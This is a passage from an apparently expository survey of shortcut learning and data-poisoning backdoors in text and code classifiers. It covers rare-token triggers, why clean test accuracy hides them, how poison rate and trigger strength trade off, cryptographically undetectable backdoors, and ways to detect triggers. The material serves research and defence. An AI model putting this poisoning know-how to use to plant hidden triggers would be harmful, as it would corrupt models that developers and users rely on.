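The advantage of a frequent cue comes partly from noise. When examples of the same group vary a lot, a small group's signal is too weak to receive much weight, but a rare feature that always looks the same can receive nearly as much as a common one. A token always looks the same at the input, which by this reasoning should help it. Inside a network such as BERT, however, its representation changes with the words around it, and the theorem does not address how much that matters. The supporting experiments used synthetic points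 and images.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

Researchers generated data from two hidden values, a core feature that predicted 90% of labels and a shortcut that predicted fewer. They mixed both into an input of 100 numbers and could scale up the shortcut to make it more available. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat, so they measured how far a network's reliance on it exceeded the ideal. When the shortcut predicted 85% of labels but was 64 times as large as the core feature, networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. Networks with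 linear units were much less biased towards the shortcut than those with ReLU units.

In their theory for a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, measured in standard deviations. Predictivity determines μ, which is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The network therefore favours the less predictive feature if its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. The theorem predicts which feature the network favours but gives little information about how strongly. It also assumes that examples lie close to their class average, and it replaces the ReLU calculation with a simpler approximation.

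In the same theory, linear networks don't favour the more available feature, which seems to contradict Lim and colleagues. They attribute the difference to how much examples vary within a group. If examples hardly vary, as Hermann and colleagues assume, the group's size stops affecting a linear network's final weights. With more variation, linear networks also favour large groups.

Predictivity in this sense is an average over the whole dataset, and every example in these experiments contained both features. A trigger appears in few examples, so the average understates how reliably it predicts the label when it is present. Across the 10,000 film reviews, the correlation with the label is only 0.10 for "mb", against 0.20 for "excellent", so a classifier that ranked cues by correlation would put "excellent" first. Naive Bayes instead gives "mb" more than three times the weight of "excellent",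 because "mb" has no effect on reviews that lack it and every review that contains it has the same label. The common description that "models prefer the strongest correlation" therefore doesn't fit this case.

Availability is harder to judge in text. A network can detect "mb" at a single position, whereas sentiment often depends on several words together, which seems to favour the trigger. But Hermann and colleagues cite a study of image networks (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) in which networks usually came to rely on the feature that a linear classifier could read most easily from them before training. Pretraining gives a text network information about praise and complaint but not about a meaningless string, so it could make the task features the more available cue, at least early in fine-tuning. Measurements of trained models are needed to show how this changes over time.

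The very wide networks in these proofs keep their internal features almost fixed. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a small model exactly and found that a weaker trigger is enough when features adapt during training. Theories with fixed features may therefore underestimate how readily a network learns a rare cue.

### Rare cues in trained networks

*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) reports the most direct test of a rare cue with correct labels. In three datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images, the researchers added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class without changing the labels. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a tenth.

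When the pattern was strong random noise across the whole image, this share increased markedly with one to three marked training images in all six reported combinations of dataset and class. Small patterns in a corner generally had less effect. Accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% for all the models, including those trained with up to 1,000 marked images. Adding the pattern to test images from other classes lowered accuracy even for networks trained without it, especially when the pattern was strong noise. Accuracy on these images began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training images.

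This is overriding, since the networks still recognised the objects in unmarked images. It is also hard to reconcile with the starvation bound, which implies that networks learn almost nothing from a cue that appears in only a handful of examples. The size of the pattern probably explains part of the gap. The bound assumes cues of equal size, but in the two-cue calculation a cue's contribution grew with the square of its input value, and noise over a whole image is a very large input. A rise of a tenth in one probability is also a much weaker effect than a changed label, which may be why it took more marked images to reduce accuracy.

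Yang and colleagues also analysed a linear regression, using a framework from Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) that divides an input into features that determine the label and a spurious cue that does not. In their analysis, the cue's effect jumps as soon as its share of the training data rises above zero, if the cue is large relative to the noise in its own direction. Lim and colleagues derived much the same condition differently. In their formula, a rare feature gets nearly full weight only when the variance is small.

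In a further experiment with natural cues, a pretrained network learned to recognise objects from photographs in which one setting, such as autumn scenery, appeared only with one kind of object. Ten such photographs significantly increased mistaken predictions of that object in five of nine trials. The other four showed no clear effect, so ten examples do not always create a shortcut, even when the cue appears with only one label. Yang and colleagues caution that they tested only images and that their results may not apply to other tasks. A token also has no equivalent of noise spread over every pixel, so experiments on text are needed to find how many texts a trigger needs.

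## Why accuracy on clean data does not reveal the backdoor

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled texts kept out of training. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a few marked images changed how networks responded to a pattern but barely affected their accuracy on unmarked images. This is partly due to arithmetic that holds for any classifier, and partly because a model can learn a second rule without disturbing the first.

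### How much a test set can register

Take two classifiers that give the same label to every text without the trigger, but may disagree on texts that contain it. If k of the N test texts contain the trigger, then

|accuracy of the first − accuracy of the second| ≤ k/N

because only those k texts can make a difference. If no test text contains the trigger, the two accuracies are identical, however strong the backdoor is.

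SST-2 has 1,821 test sentences. Suppose "mb" appears in one ordinary sentence in 100,000. There is then a 98% chance that no test sentence contains it. A developer would need about 300,000 test sentences for a 95% chance of including at least one with the token.

A few stray occurrences of the trigger in the test set would do little to reveal the backdoor either. If ten test sentences contained "mb" and half of them were favourable, the backdoor would cause at most five more errors, or 0.27 percentage points. That is less than the standard error, which at 92% accuracy is √(0.92 × 0.08/1,821), or about 0.6 points (roughly 12 sentences).

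This standard error describes how accuracy varies from one sample of sentences to another. Running the poisoned classifier and an unpoisoned version on the same sentences would show every changed answer, but developers rarely have both. Even with both, some answers could differ for another reason, because two training runs on identical data can disagree on some sentences when they start from different random weights.

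### When the test set contains the cue

A test set often comes from the same source as the training data and so contains the same natural shortcuts. Suppose a director's name appears in 5% of the reviews on one website, and 90% of those reviews are positive. A classifier that labels every review with the name positive is right on 90% of them. If the task features alone would make it right on 85% of them, the shortcut raises overall test accuracy by 0.25 points. On another website, where only half the reviews with the name are positive, the same shortcut lowers accuracy by 1.75 points.

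Accuracy on clean data does not reveal a backdoor because the test set lacks the trigger, so the backdoor does not affect the score. Clean accuracy is also misleading when a classifier relies on a natural shortcut, such as a director's name, because the shortcut can raise the score if the test set contains it. Testing on text from a new source can expose the shortcut, but it does not expose a trigger such as "mb", which is just as rare there.

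A backdoor can also raise the score if the developer takes the test set from the poisoned collection. Of 1,000 reviews held out from the film-review set, about ten contain "mb". With dirty-label poisoning, these are favourable reviews labelled negative. An unaffected classifier with 92% accuracy would classify about nine of them as positive, and those answers would be scored as mistakes. The backdoored classifier would match all ten labels and score 0.9 percentage points higher, so a developer who chose between the two on this score would pick the backdoored one. With clean-label poisoning, the advantage shrinks to less than 0.1 points because the unaffected classifier already gets most of the ten right.

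### Room for a second rule

The bound assumes two classifiers that agree on all ordinary text. Whether training can produce a backdoored classifier like that depends on whether the model can learn an extra rule as well as the task. Manoj and Blum call their measure of this ability memorisation capacity.

The analysis assumes that at least one classifier available to the learner labels all clean data correctly. The attacker applies a patch, a change that leaves the true label as it was, such as adding "mb" to a review. The memorisation capacity is the largest number of irrelevant sets the learner can memorise, where irrelevant sets are separate sets of inputs that never occur in clean data. There are 2^k ways to label k such sets positive or negative. The learner can memorise them if, for every one of these labellings, some available classifier gives each set its assigned label and still labels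 clean data correctly with probability 1.

Suppose, for example, that a word-count classifier has weights for three strings that never occur in clean reviews. These weights don't affect the score of any clean review, so they can take any value. In a review of limited length, a large enough weight outweighs everything else. The classifier can therefore assign either label to the reviews containing each string, in all eight combinations, so its capacity is at least three.

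If the software deletes unfamiliar strings before the classifier processes a review, a favourable review with "mb" becomes identical to the same review without it. No classifier can then label one negative and the other positive, so it has no capacity to learn a backdoor triggered by "mb". Most modern text classifiers lack this protection because their software splits an unfamiliar string into known pieces and passes those to the classifier.

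*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates theorems showing that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity for the patched sets is above zero, and that no attack can meet the theory's conditions for success if the capacity is zero. A capacity of at least k allows k different triggers at once.

The proof also gives a number of poisoned examples that is sufficient. Up to a constant factor, it is

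(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs that may escape the backdoor, δ is the permitted probability that the attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. The size of the clean training set does not appear, which is why the poison rate can be tiny. As an estimate, though, the formula is of little use. A linear classifier with 10,000 word features has a V of about 10,000, so for an ε of 5% the formula gives about 200,000 examples, while 100 were plenty for "mb" in the hand calculation. It is a guarantee for the worst case.

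Manoj and Blum also describe a case where training error does reveal the poison. The patch must move an input by no more than the margin of the clean data, and the learner must limit the weights to the length that margin requires. The earlier example with one task feature worth +1 or −1 fits these conditions. The margin is 1, adding "mb" moves a review by 1, and the weights can have a length of at most 1. To fit a clearly favourable review labelled negative, the classifier needed weights of 1 and −2, which have a combined length of √5, or about 2.2. This exceeds the limit, so the classifier cannot fit the poisoned reviews, and they remain as training errors.

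That test works only if some classifier fits the clean data perfectly, with a margin the developer knows. Real datasets contain accidental labelling mistakes, which also cause errors.

### A rare cue with correct labels

Memorisation capacity shows that a harmless-looking second rule can exist, but not how strongly a model follows it when the cue is rare and the labels are correct. Yang and colleagues' analysis of linear regression covers this case.

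In the training data, two classes of points scatter around opposite centres. A share γ of the positive class also carries a fixed cue in a separate direction, where the other points contain only noise. Suppose each centre lies one standard deviation from the midpoint, so the best classifier is right 84.1% of the time. Solving the regression gives the accuracies below, which depend on the cue's size relative to the noise in its direction.

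| Share of positive class with the cue | Accuracy without the cue | Negative examples with the cue added, cue 10 times the noise | Negative examples with the cue added, cue 100 times the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.01% | 84.1% | 84.0% | 74.8% |
| 0.1% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 56.6% |
| 1% | 84.1% | 74.8% | 50.6% |

Accuracy on examples without the cue is the same to one decimal place in every row. As more positive examples carry the cue, the damage grows slowly if the cue is weak, but a strong cue does most of its damage by the time one positive example in a thousand carries it.

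The damage levels off near 50% here because correct labels limit the cue's weight, as they do in clean-label poisoning. On an easier task, with centres two standard deviations from the midpoint, the cue could only lower accuracy on marked negative examples from 97.7% to about 93%.

The model assumes unlimited data, so it does not directly explain how a few images could have an effect. Yang and colleagues say they do not claim that the analysis carries over to neural networks.

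The image experiments give stronger evidence that clean accuracy is stable on MNIST (handwritten digits) than on Fashion (clothing pictures). Accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the models trained on MNIST. On Fashion, it ranged from 85.9% to 90.3%, with a standard deviation of one point. These ranges pool models trained with different patterns, numbers of marked images and random starts. They rule out a collapse in accuracy, but a loss of half a point on Fashion could easily go unnoticed.

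Other measurements indicate that the networks stored something about the marked images that accuracy on clean data did not reveal. On the digits, the network's weights for the corner pixels under one of the small patterns grew as the number of marked images rose. Yang and colleagues also trained a second model to guess, from a network's outputs, whether an image had been part of that network's training set. When there were few marked images, the second model's guesses were generally more accurate for them than for other images.

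### Wrong labels and learned features

Seddik and Seddik solved a similar model for dirty-label poisoning. Their clean data form two Gaussian clouds, one per class, with centres at μ and −μ and the same spread. The attacker takes a share π of the positive class, adds a trigger of strength α in direction v, and changes the labels to negative. The training data then consist of three clusters:

| Cluster | Share of all training data | Centre | Label |
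|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive | (1 − π)/2 | μ | +1 |
| Clean negative | 1/2 | −μ | −1 |
| Poisoned | π/2 | μ + αv | −1 |

Here π is a share of one class, so a π of 2% means a poison rate of 1% of the whole set.

The classifier is a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and it labels an input positive if f(x) is above zero. The first term is an ordinary weighted sum. The second measures how far the input lies along a direction u and squares the result, so it responds mainly to inputs far out in that direction. Training sets w, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between f(x) and the label.

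The results depend on two distances, both measured in standard deviations of the noise. The first, S, is the distance from the midpoint to a class centre. The best clean classifier has an accuracy of Φ(S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an S of 1.5 gives 93.3%. The second, A, is the size of the trigger and is proportional to α. The main results are for a hidden trigger, meaning one whose direction carries no information about the true class.

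A neuron with β fixed at zero stands for a network whose internal features do not change during training, and only its weighted sum can respond to the trigger. If a neuron's direction u has adapted to the trigger, its squared term can respond as well.

The difference follows from the residuals. An unpoisoned classifier with S = 1.5 gives the centre of the positive class a score of 0.69. The poisoned examples have the label −1, so the error there is −1.69. When π is small, the weight in the trigger's direction is about the poisoned share of the data times the displacement times this error:

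(π/2) × A × (−1.69) ≈ −0.85πA

A triggered test input lies a distance A along that direction, so its score changes by about −0.85πA². For the squared term, the same reasoning gives a β of about −0.85πA², which is multiplied by A²/2 and changes the score by about −0.42πA⁴. The trigger's size A affects both the learned coefficient and the test input's feature value, so squaring the feature raises the power of A from two to four.

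These approximations hold while the changes are small. For very rare poison and strong triggers, the attack success rate approaches

Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × g)

where g is πA²/(πA² + 2) with fixed features and πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4) with learned ones. At S = 1.5, this rises from 6.7%, the ordinary error rate, towards a ceiling of 98.5%. To keep the success rate constant as the poison gets rarer, the attacker must keep πA² constant in one regime and πA⁴ in the other. The required strength therefore grows as π^(−1/2) with fixed features and as π^(−1/4) with learned ones.

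With 100 times less poison, the trigger must be 100^(1/2) = 10 times stronger if features are fixed, but only 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times stronger if they are learned. For a success rate of 90% at S = 1.5, the limiting formulas give these trigger sizes:

| Poisoned share of the positive class | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

Clean accuracy is Φ(S) + O(π²) in both regimes, so when π is small, halving it cuts the change in accuracy to about a quarter or less. The poison moves the boundary slightly towards the positive class. Because the boundary starts midway between two equal clouds, the positive examples it newly misclassifies and the negative examples it newly classifies correctly cancel out, leaving no change proportional to π.

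At S = 1.5 and a π of 1%, accuracy falls by about 0.28 points on positive examples and rises by the same amount on negative ones. These changes cancel in overall accuracy, but measuring each class separately reveals a small gap of 0.56 points. To distinguish this gap from sampling noise at two standard errors, a developer would need about 16,000 test examples per class. The developer would also have to know that an unpoisoned model has no such gap, which is hard to assume because few real tasks have two equally difficult classes.

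Aiming u at the trigger is an idealisation, since a real network has to learn the direction. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters together with π = 10%, the learned direction's overlap with the trigger was 95% of the maximum at A = 4 and 64% at A = 16. The attack success rate stayed within three points of the best possible. Perfect alignment also matters less as the poison gets rarer, because the squared term dominates once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, which is 32% at π = 1% and 10% at π = 0.01%. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 3%, so frozen random features would still miss the trigger.

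The experiments support the two exponents. At a π of 1% and a strength of 5, the attack success rate on synthetic data was 70% with feature learning and 33% without, and clean accuracy was 93% in both cases. On data based on MNIST, with a strength of 1, the attack success rates were 97% and 15%. But clean accuracy there was 97% with feature learning and 85% without, whereas the theory gives both the same value. Something besides the response to the trigger must therefore differ between the two models, and it may account for part of the gap in attack success. According to the method description, the models were also trained on points drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to the images, which would make this a weaker test on real data than the dataset name suggests.

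The model is only an analogy for text. It has one neuron, unlimited training data and a trigger whose strength can vary continuously, whereas a token is either present or absent. The closest counterpart to strength might be the length of the token's vector or the number of tokens in a phrase. The noise also differs, because a word-count feature for a token that never occurs in clean text does not vary there at all. A is large when clean data vary little in the trigger's direction, so here it has no upper limit, and even a weak trigger in a small share of the data would reach the ceiling.

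This may also explain why the two theories differ on what an attacker needs. In Manoj and Blum's theory, the attacker only needs enough poisoned examples, whereas in Seddik and Seddik's formulas, the result depends on the poisoned examples' share of the training data. If the clean data grew tenfold and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, the trigger would have to be 1.8 times as strong, even with learned features. Seddik and Seddik offer their result as an explanation for the near-constant number of poisoned documents found in experiments on language models, but on its own it implies only that the attack weakens mildly as poisoned examples become rarer. The capacity argument fits a constant number better, because it gives the trigger a direction that clean data never use.

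### Testing without knowing the trigger

A tester who suspects a backdoor can try inputs outside a fixed test set, but even unlimited freedom to choose them will not reveal every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer hired to build a classifier can make it appear to behave normally while keeping a hidden way to change its output.

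A backdoor can be built with digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message so that anyone can verify the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The trainer adds a component that changes the classifier's output only when the input carries a valid signature. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing such an input, so the backdoored classifier and the original give the same answers on everything the tester tries. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for any classifier, under standard cryptographic assumptions. For certain algorithms based on random features, they also construct backdoors that remain undetectable when the tester can inspect the weights and the training data. To plant these, the dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

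These attackers can do things that someone who only adds texts to a dataset cannot. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning cannot produce the same kind of secrecy if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels. Suppose 500 labelled examples are enough to install the rule. A defender with 500 examples of the same kind, each marked as triggered or not, can run the same training procedure and obtain a working copy of the rule. So a defender can learn any rule that poisoning can install, using the same number of examples.

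Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the argument. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when a secret key selected a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to recover as a known cryptographic problem. Reconstruction requires examples of triggered inputs, so it doesn't help a developer who has only clean test data. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the proof covers only reconstruction.

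A simpler test could help detect a backdoor triggered by a single rare token. The tester adds a candidate token to texts that the classifier labels correctly and counts how many predictions change. The share of test texts containing the token rises from almost zero to 100%, so the bound of k/N no longer limits the effect that the tester can measure. With 200 favourable reviews and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, trying every token takes six million predictions, which is practical for a small classifier. If a token changes none of the 200 predictions, it would probably change fewer than 1.5% of predictions on similar reviews.

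The search becomes impractical for longer triggers. There are 900 million ordered pairs of tokens, and far too many five-word sequences of everyday words, like the shorter sentence in Dai and Chen's experiments, to test them all. A token's effect may also depend on its position in the text. A negative result therefore applies only to the tokens, positions and texts tested.

Inserting a word can change predictions even without a backdoor, so the tester needs a comparison. "Dreadful" would turn many favourable reviews negative because of its meaning, and an unfamiliar string may slightly disturb an unpoisoned classifier, just as strong noise lowered the accuracy of unpoisoned image networks. The result is suspicious when a meaningless token moves nearly all texts to the same label but similar strings have little effect. If an unpoisoned classifier of the same type is available, the tester can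 run the same texts through it and subtract its rate of changed predictions from that of the suspect classifier.

A developer with access to the training set could also apply Manoj and Blum's result on adversarial training, which fits each example together with all its permitted patched versions. Suppose adding "mb" is one of the permitted patches. Clean favourable reviews must then be classified as positive even with "mb" added, while poisoned favourable reviews containing it must be classified as negative. No classifier can meet both requirements on such similar texts, so the training error stays high if there are enough poisoned examples. The developer must specify the possible patches in advance but need not know which one the attacker used.

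## One-sided words in ordinary datasets

The token "mb" is an artificial case, but milder one-sided words occur in datasets that nobody has tampered with. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, the task behind the SNLI and MNLI datasets. Each example pairs a premise sentence with a hypothesis sentence. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, and contradiction or neutral otherwise. Since the label depends on how the two sentences relate, it should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone.

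### Clues in the hypothesis

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two MNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

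The clues came from how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and had to write one sentence for each label, and many took the same shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they often negated it, which made "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strong signs of contradiction. Others wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out most activities in a photo caption. For entailment, they replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample entailment was about "animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most closely tied to entailment in the dataset.

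Few of these words are common. The five most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2% of the contradicting hypotheses, so fastText must have combined many uncommon clues to reach 67% accuracy.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that read both sentences also use the clues. They divided the test examples into easy ones, which fastText had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. DIIN, a strong neural network at the time, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap suggests that DIIN used the clues, but the hard examples may also be hard for other reasons. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) describes a more direct test, which pairs the hypotheses with uninformative premises so that only the hypothesis can help. RoBERTa had a hypothesis bias of 23.3 percentage points by this measure. It scored below chance on the hard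 hypotheses, as one would expect if the clues there point to the wrong label.

According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the link between negation and contradiction exists in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports similar clues in hypotheses written by language models, so replacing crowdworkers with models doesn't solve the problem.

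### Word overlap and HANS

A shortcut can also depend on word overlap between the two sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) asked whether models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. That rule fails for the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", which reverses who paid whom.

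"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tests the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all appear in it. In MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, the paper counts 2,158 that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise only, so a model could learn a separate shortcut for negation and keep the overlap rule. Complete overlap occurs in 0.6% of the training pairs, and 89% of those are labeled entailment. This looks like a rare cue with a strong link to one label, although partial overlap is much more common and may teach a model the same habit.

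McCoy and colleagues tested for the habit with HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. In every pair the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but in half of them it doesn't follow from the premise. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four were nearly always right when the premise entailed the hypothesis. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI but 0% on HANS pairs where the hypothesis just swapped the premise's subject and object. Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored 75% on the entailments and 77% on the rest, so general difficulty doesn't explain the models' one-sided errors.

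The models generally did very well on HANS after the researchers added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data. BERT's accuracy on MNLI barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. As with a backdoor, a model that relied on the cue and one that didn't scored almost the same on the ordinary test set. But when the researchers left entailed passive sentences out of the added data, BERT got every such example wrong, probably because it had learned that passives signal non-entailment.

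### Newer models

The BERT result still holds. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI ten times, and the models averaged 84% accuracy on MNLI and 52% on HANS. They labeled 94.7% of the HANS pairs "entailment". Since half the pairs are entailments, these figures imply an accuracy of about 97% on that half and 7% on the other.

GPT-4o did much better when Min and colleagues asked it for the answers directly, scoring 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. The reason is unclear. GPT-4o is far larger than BERT, and the researchers did not fine-tune it on MNLI, where BERT picks up the shortcut. GPT-4o's training data may also have included HANS, which has been public since 2019. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

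A model can score better on HANS without relying less on surface cues. When Min and colleagues added a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MNLI. The representations exaggerated small differences in wording and pushed the model towards "not entailed", which is the correct answer for half of HANS. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models generally do better on inference pairs with more word overlap, but this is only a correlation, and those pairs may also be easier in other ways.

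A correlation in the data does not prove that a model relies on it. In Ravuru and Srivastava's rewriting tests, contradiction cues affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Before rewriting anything, they looked at examples that contain a cue but whose correct label is not the one the cue usually accompanies. A model that relies on "never" should choose "contradiction" unusually often on such examples. This check isn't conclusive by itself, because sentences with "never" may share other features that mislead the model.

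### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues count every link between a single word and a label as spurious, so they would treat all these words as artefacts. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single word, and they attribute departures from this balance to bias in data collection.

Their model of that bias starts with balanced examples. Whenever a person comes across a negative example containing "amazing", the person discards it with probability r and draws another. The share of examples with "amazing" that are positive then becomes

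1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the share is 66.7%, and the word needs about 225 occurrences to reach a z-score of 5. If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%, and the word needs about 9,000. A larger dataset will therefore contain more detectable artefacts even if the people who made it were no more biased.

Gardner and colleagues also tested whether models respond to such words. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest, counting only words that occurred at least 20 times. They gave the model one word at a time and left the other sentence empty. When ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was trained on SNLI, the average probability of a label was higher with its high-scoring words than with its low-scoring ones, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The difference was only 2.2 points for RoBERTa on entailment in RTE,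 a dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to putting all these words in one category. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the opinion positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Whether a word predicts the label (informativeness) is therefore separate from whether the label stays the same when the word is replaced (invariance).

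He shows this with a toy grammar in which each sentence has a topic, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. In the table, half of all sentences are positive, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Word | How writers use it | Share of its sentences that are positive | Does replacing it with its opposite number change the sentiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" (or "sushi") | More often in favourable sentences | 80% | No |
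| "delicious" (or "disappointing") | Negated one time in ten, whatever the opinion | 90% | Yes |
| "delicious" (or "disappointing") | Negated half the time, whatever the opinion | 50% | Yes |

In the last row, "delicious" does not predict the label by itself, though the sentiment still depends on it. In the second row it predicts the label well, even though nobody has introduced any bias, because writers negate fewer than half of their sentences. No word would be informative only if topic and opinion were unrelated and negation occurred in exactly half of both the positive and the negative sentences, and ordinary text will almost never meet these conditions.

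Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone cannot identify the harmful correlations, and that someone who knows the task has to judge which words should not affect the label. Gardner and colleagues make a small concession to this view. They accept that some word pairs almost determine the answer in a grammar task where the model decides which word a prepositional phrase belongs to, and they don't count those pairs as artefacts.

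The judgement is easy for "mb" but harder for negation. A "not" can turn an entailment into a contradiction, so a model will make mistakes if it ignores the word or if it answers "contradiction" every time the word appears. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) treats features on which the label really depends as a separate class, and argues that they are the more common kind in language tasks. A model should use these words together with their context, but should ignore "mb" altogether.

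### Natural backdoors

A natural backdoor is a trigger that works on a model trained on unpoisoned data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for such triggers in models that process program code. In one of their tasks, defect detection, the model classifies C code as vulnerable or not. In another, code search, it ranks functions by how well they match an English query.

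They recovered the triggers by inversion, a method that defenders use to find planted backdoors. An algorithm inserts a random string of tokens into clean code as a variable or function name, then changes the tokens step by step to increase the model's probability of a chosen label across many samples. If a short string can push most samples to that label, the model may contain a backdoor.

In defect detection, the natural triggers' success rates for the two target labels were 62% and 74% on UniXcoder, 18% and 57% on CodeBERT, and 3% and 10% on CodeT5. The success rate is the share of samples that the model gave the target label only after the trigger was added. Triggers that the researchers planted for comparison succeeded almost every time. The natural triggers' results are less impressive because the models' ordinary accuracy was only 60% to 66%. Such models probably have many samples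 near the decision boundary, where a small disturbance is enough to change the label.

Inversion also finds any string a model is sensitive to, even if the sensitivity doesn't come from a correlation in the training data. One of the CodeBERT triggers for defect detection contained the tokens "Token", which occurs in two samples of that dataset, and "Choice", which occurs in none, so the model cannot have learned from the defect labels what "Choice" predicts.

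Chen and colleagues looked for one-sided tokens directly in the data for code search and code summarisation. For each token, they calculated the share of its occurrences that fell under the target, then how many standard deviations this share lay above the average for all tokens. They call the result a z-score, but unlike the z-score Gardner and colleagues use, it doesn't account for how often a token occurs, so tokens that are one-sided by chance can score highly. Every CodeBERT trigger they examined for these two tasks contained at least one token with a score above 3, their threshold for bias.

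They then removed tokens from the triggers one at a time. One code-search trigger had five parts, and only "filename" scored above the threshold, at 6.5. With the full trigger in place, the altered code ranked on average 31% of the way down the results. Without "filename" it ranked 41% down, so the trigger was weaker. Removing the other tokens generally had little effect, and the pattern was similar in summarisation. This test is better evidence than the correlation because it changes the input and measures the response.

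The model's response to "filename" is less clearly a mistake. The target queries contained the word "file", and a function with a variable called "filename" often does handle files. Other high-scoring tokens included "close", "read" and "write", in triggers meant to produce those same words in a summary. Programmers choose names to convey what code does, so names are useful evidence for a model. But renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does. In one example, changing "path" to "filename" moved a function with a hard-coded secret key from sixth to second place for the query "Read credentials from file". By Eisenstein's invariance test, this change in ranking is an error, even though the name is usually informative.

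A high score was not enough to make a token a good trigger, either. When Chen and colleagues used the five highest-scoring tokens as triggers for code search, the tokens worked only slightly better than five random ones and much worse than the inverted triggers. High-scoring tokens are also not necessarily rare. "Filename" occurs in 3.7% of the Python samples, so its frequency is closer to that of "excellent" in the film reviews than to that of "mb".

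Two further results suggest that the data matter more than the training procedure. Triggers transferred better between different models fine-tuned on the same dataset than between models of the same type fine-tuned on different datasets. In defect detection, changing any of seven training settings, such as the learning rate or batch size, left the success rate at around 40%. But every retrained model started from the same pretrained CodeBERT, so the second result cannot separate the effect of the fine-tuning data from that of pretraining. The token removals are similarly limited because Chen and colleagues took "filename" out of the trigger but left it in the training data. The removals show that the finished model responds to the token, but not where it learned to do so.

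## Experiments that plant a token and measure the result

Researchers put a token into the training data themselves to find out where a model learned to respond to it. They train one model on the altered data and another on the original. If only the first model outputs the target label when the token appears, the added examples are the cause. Researchers can also vary how many texts contain the token, how common it is in clean text, and whether the labels are correct. Many published experiments change several of these at once, which makes them hard to compare.

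### Rare words in a fifth of the training data

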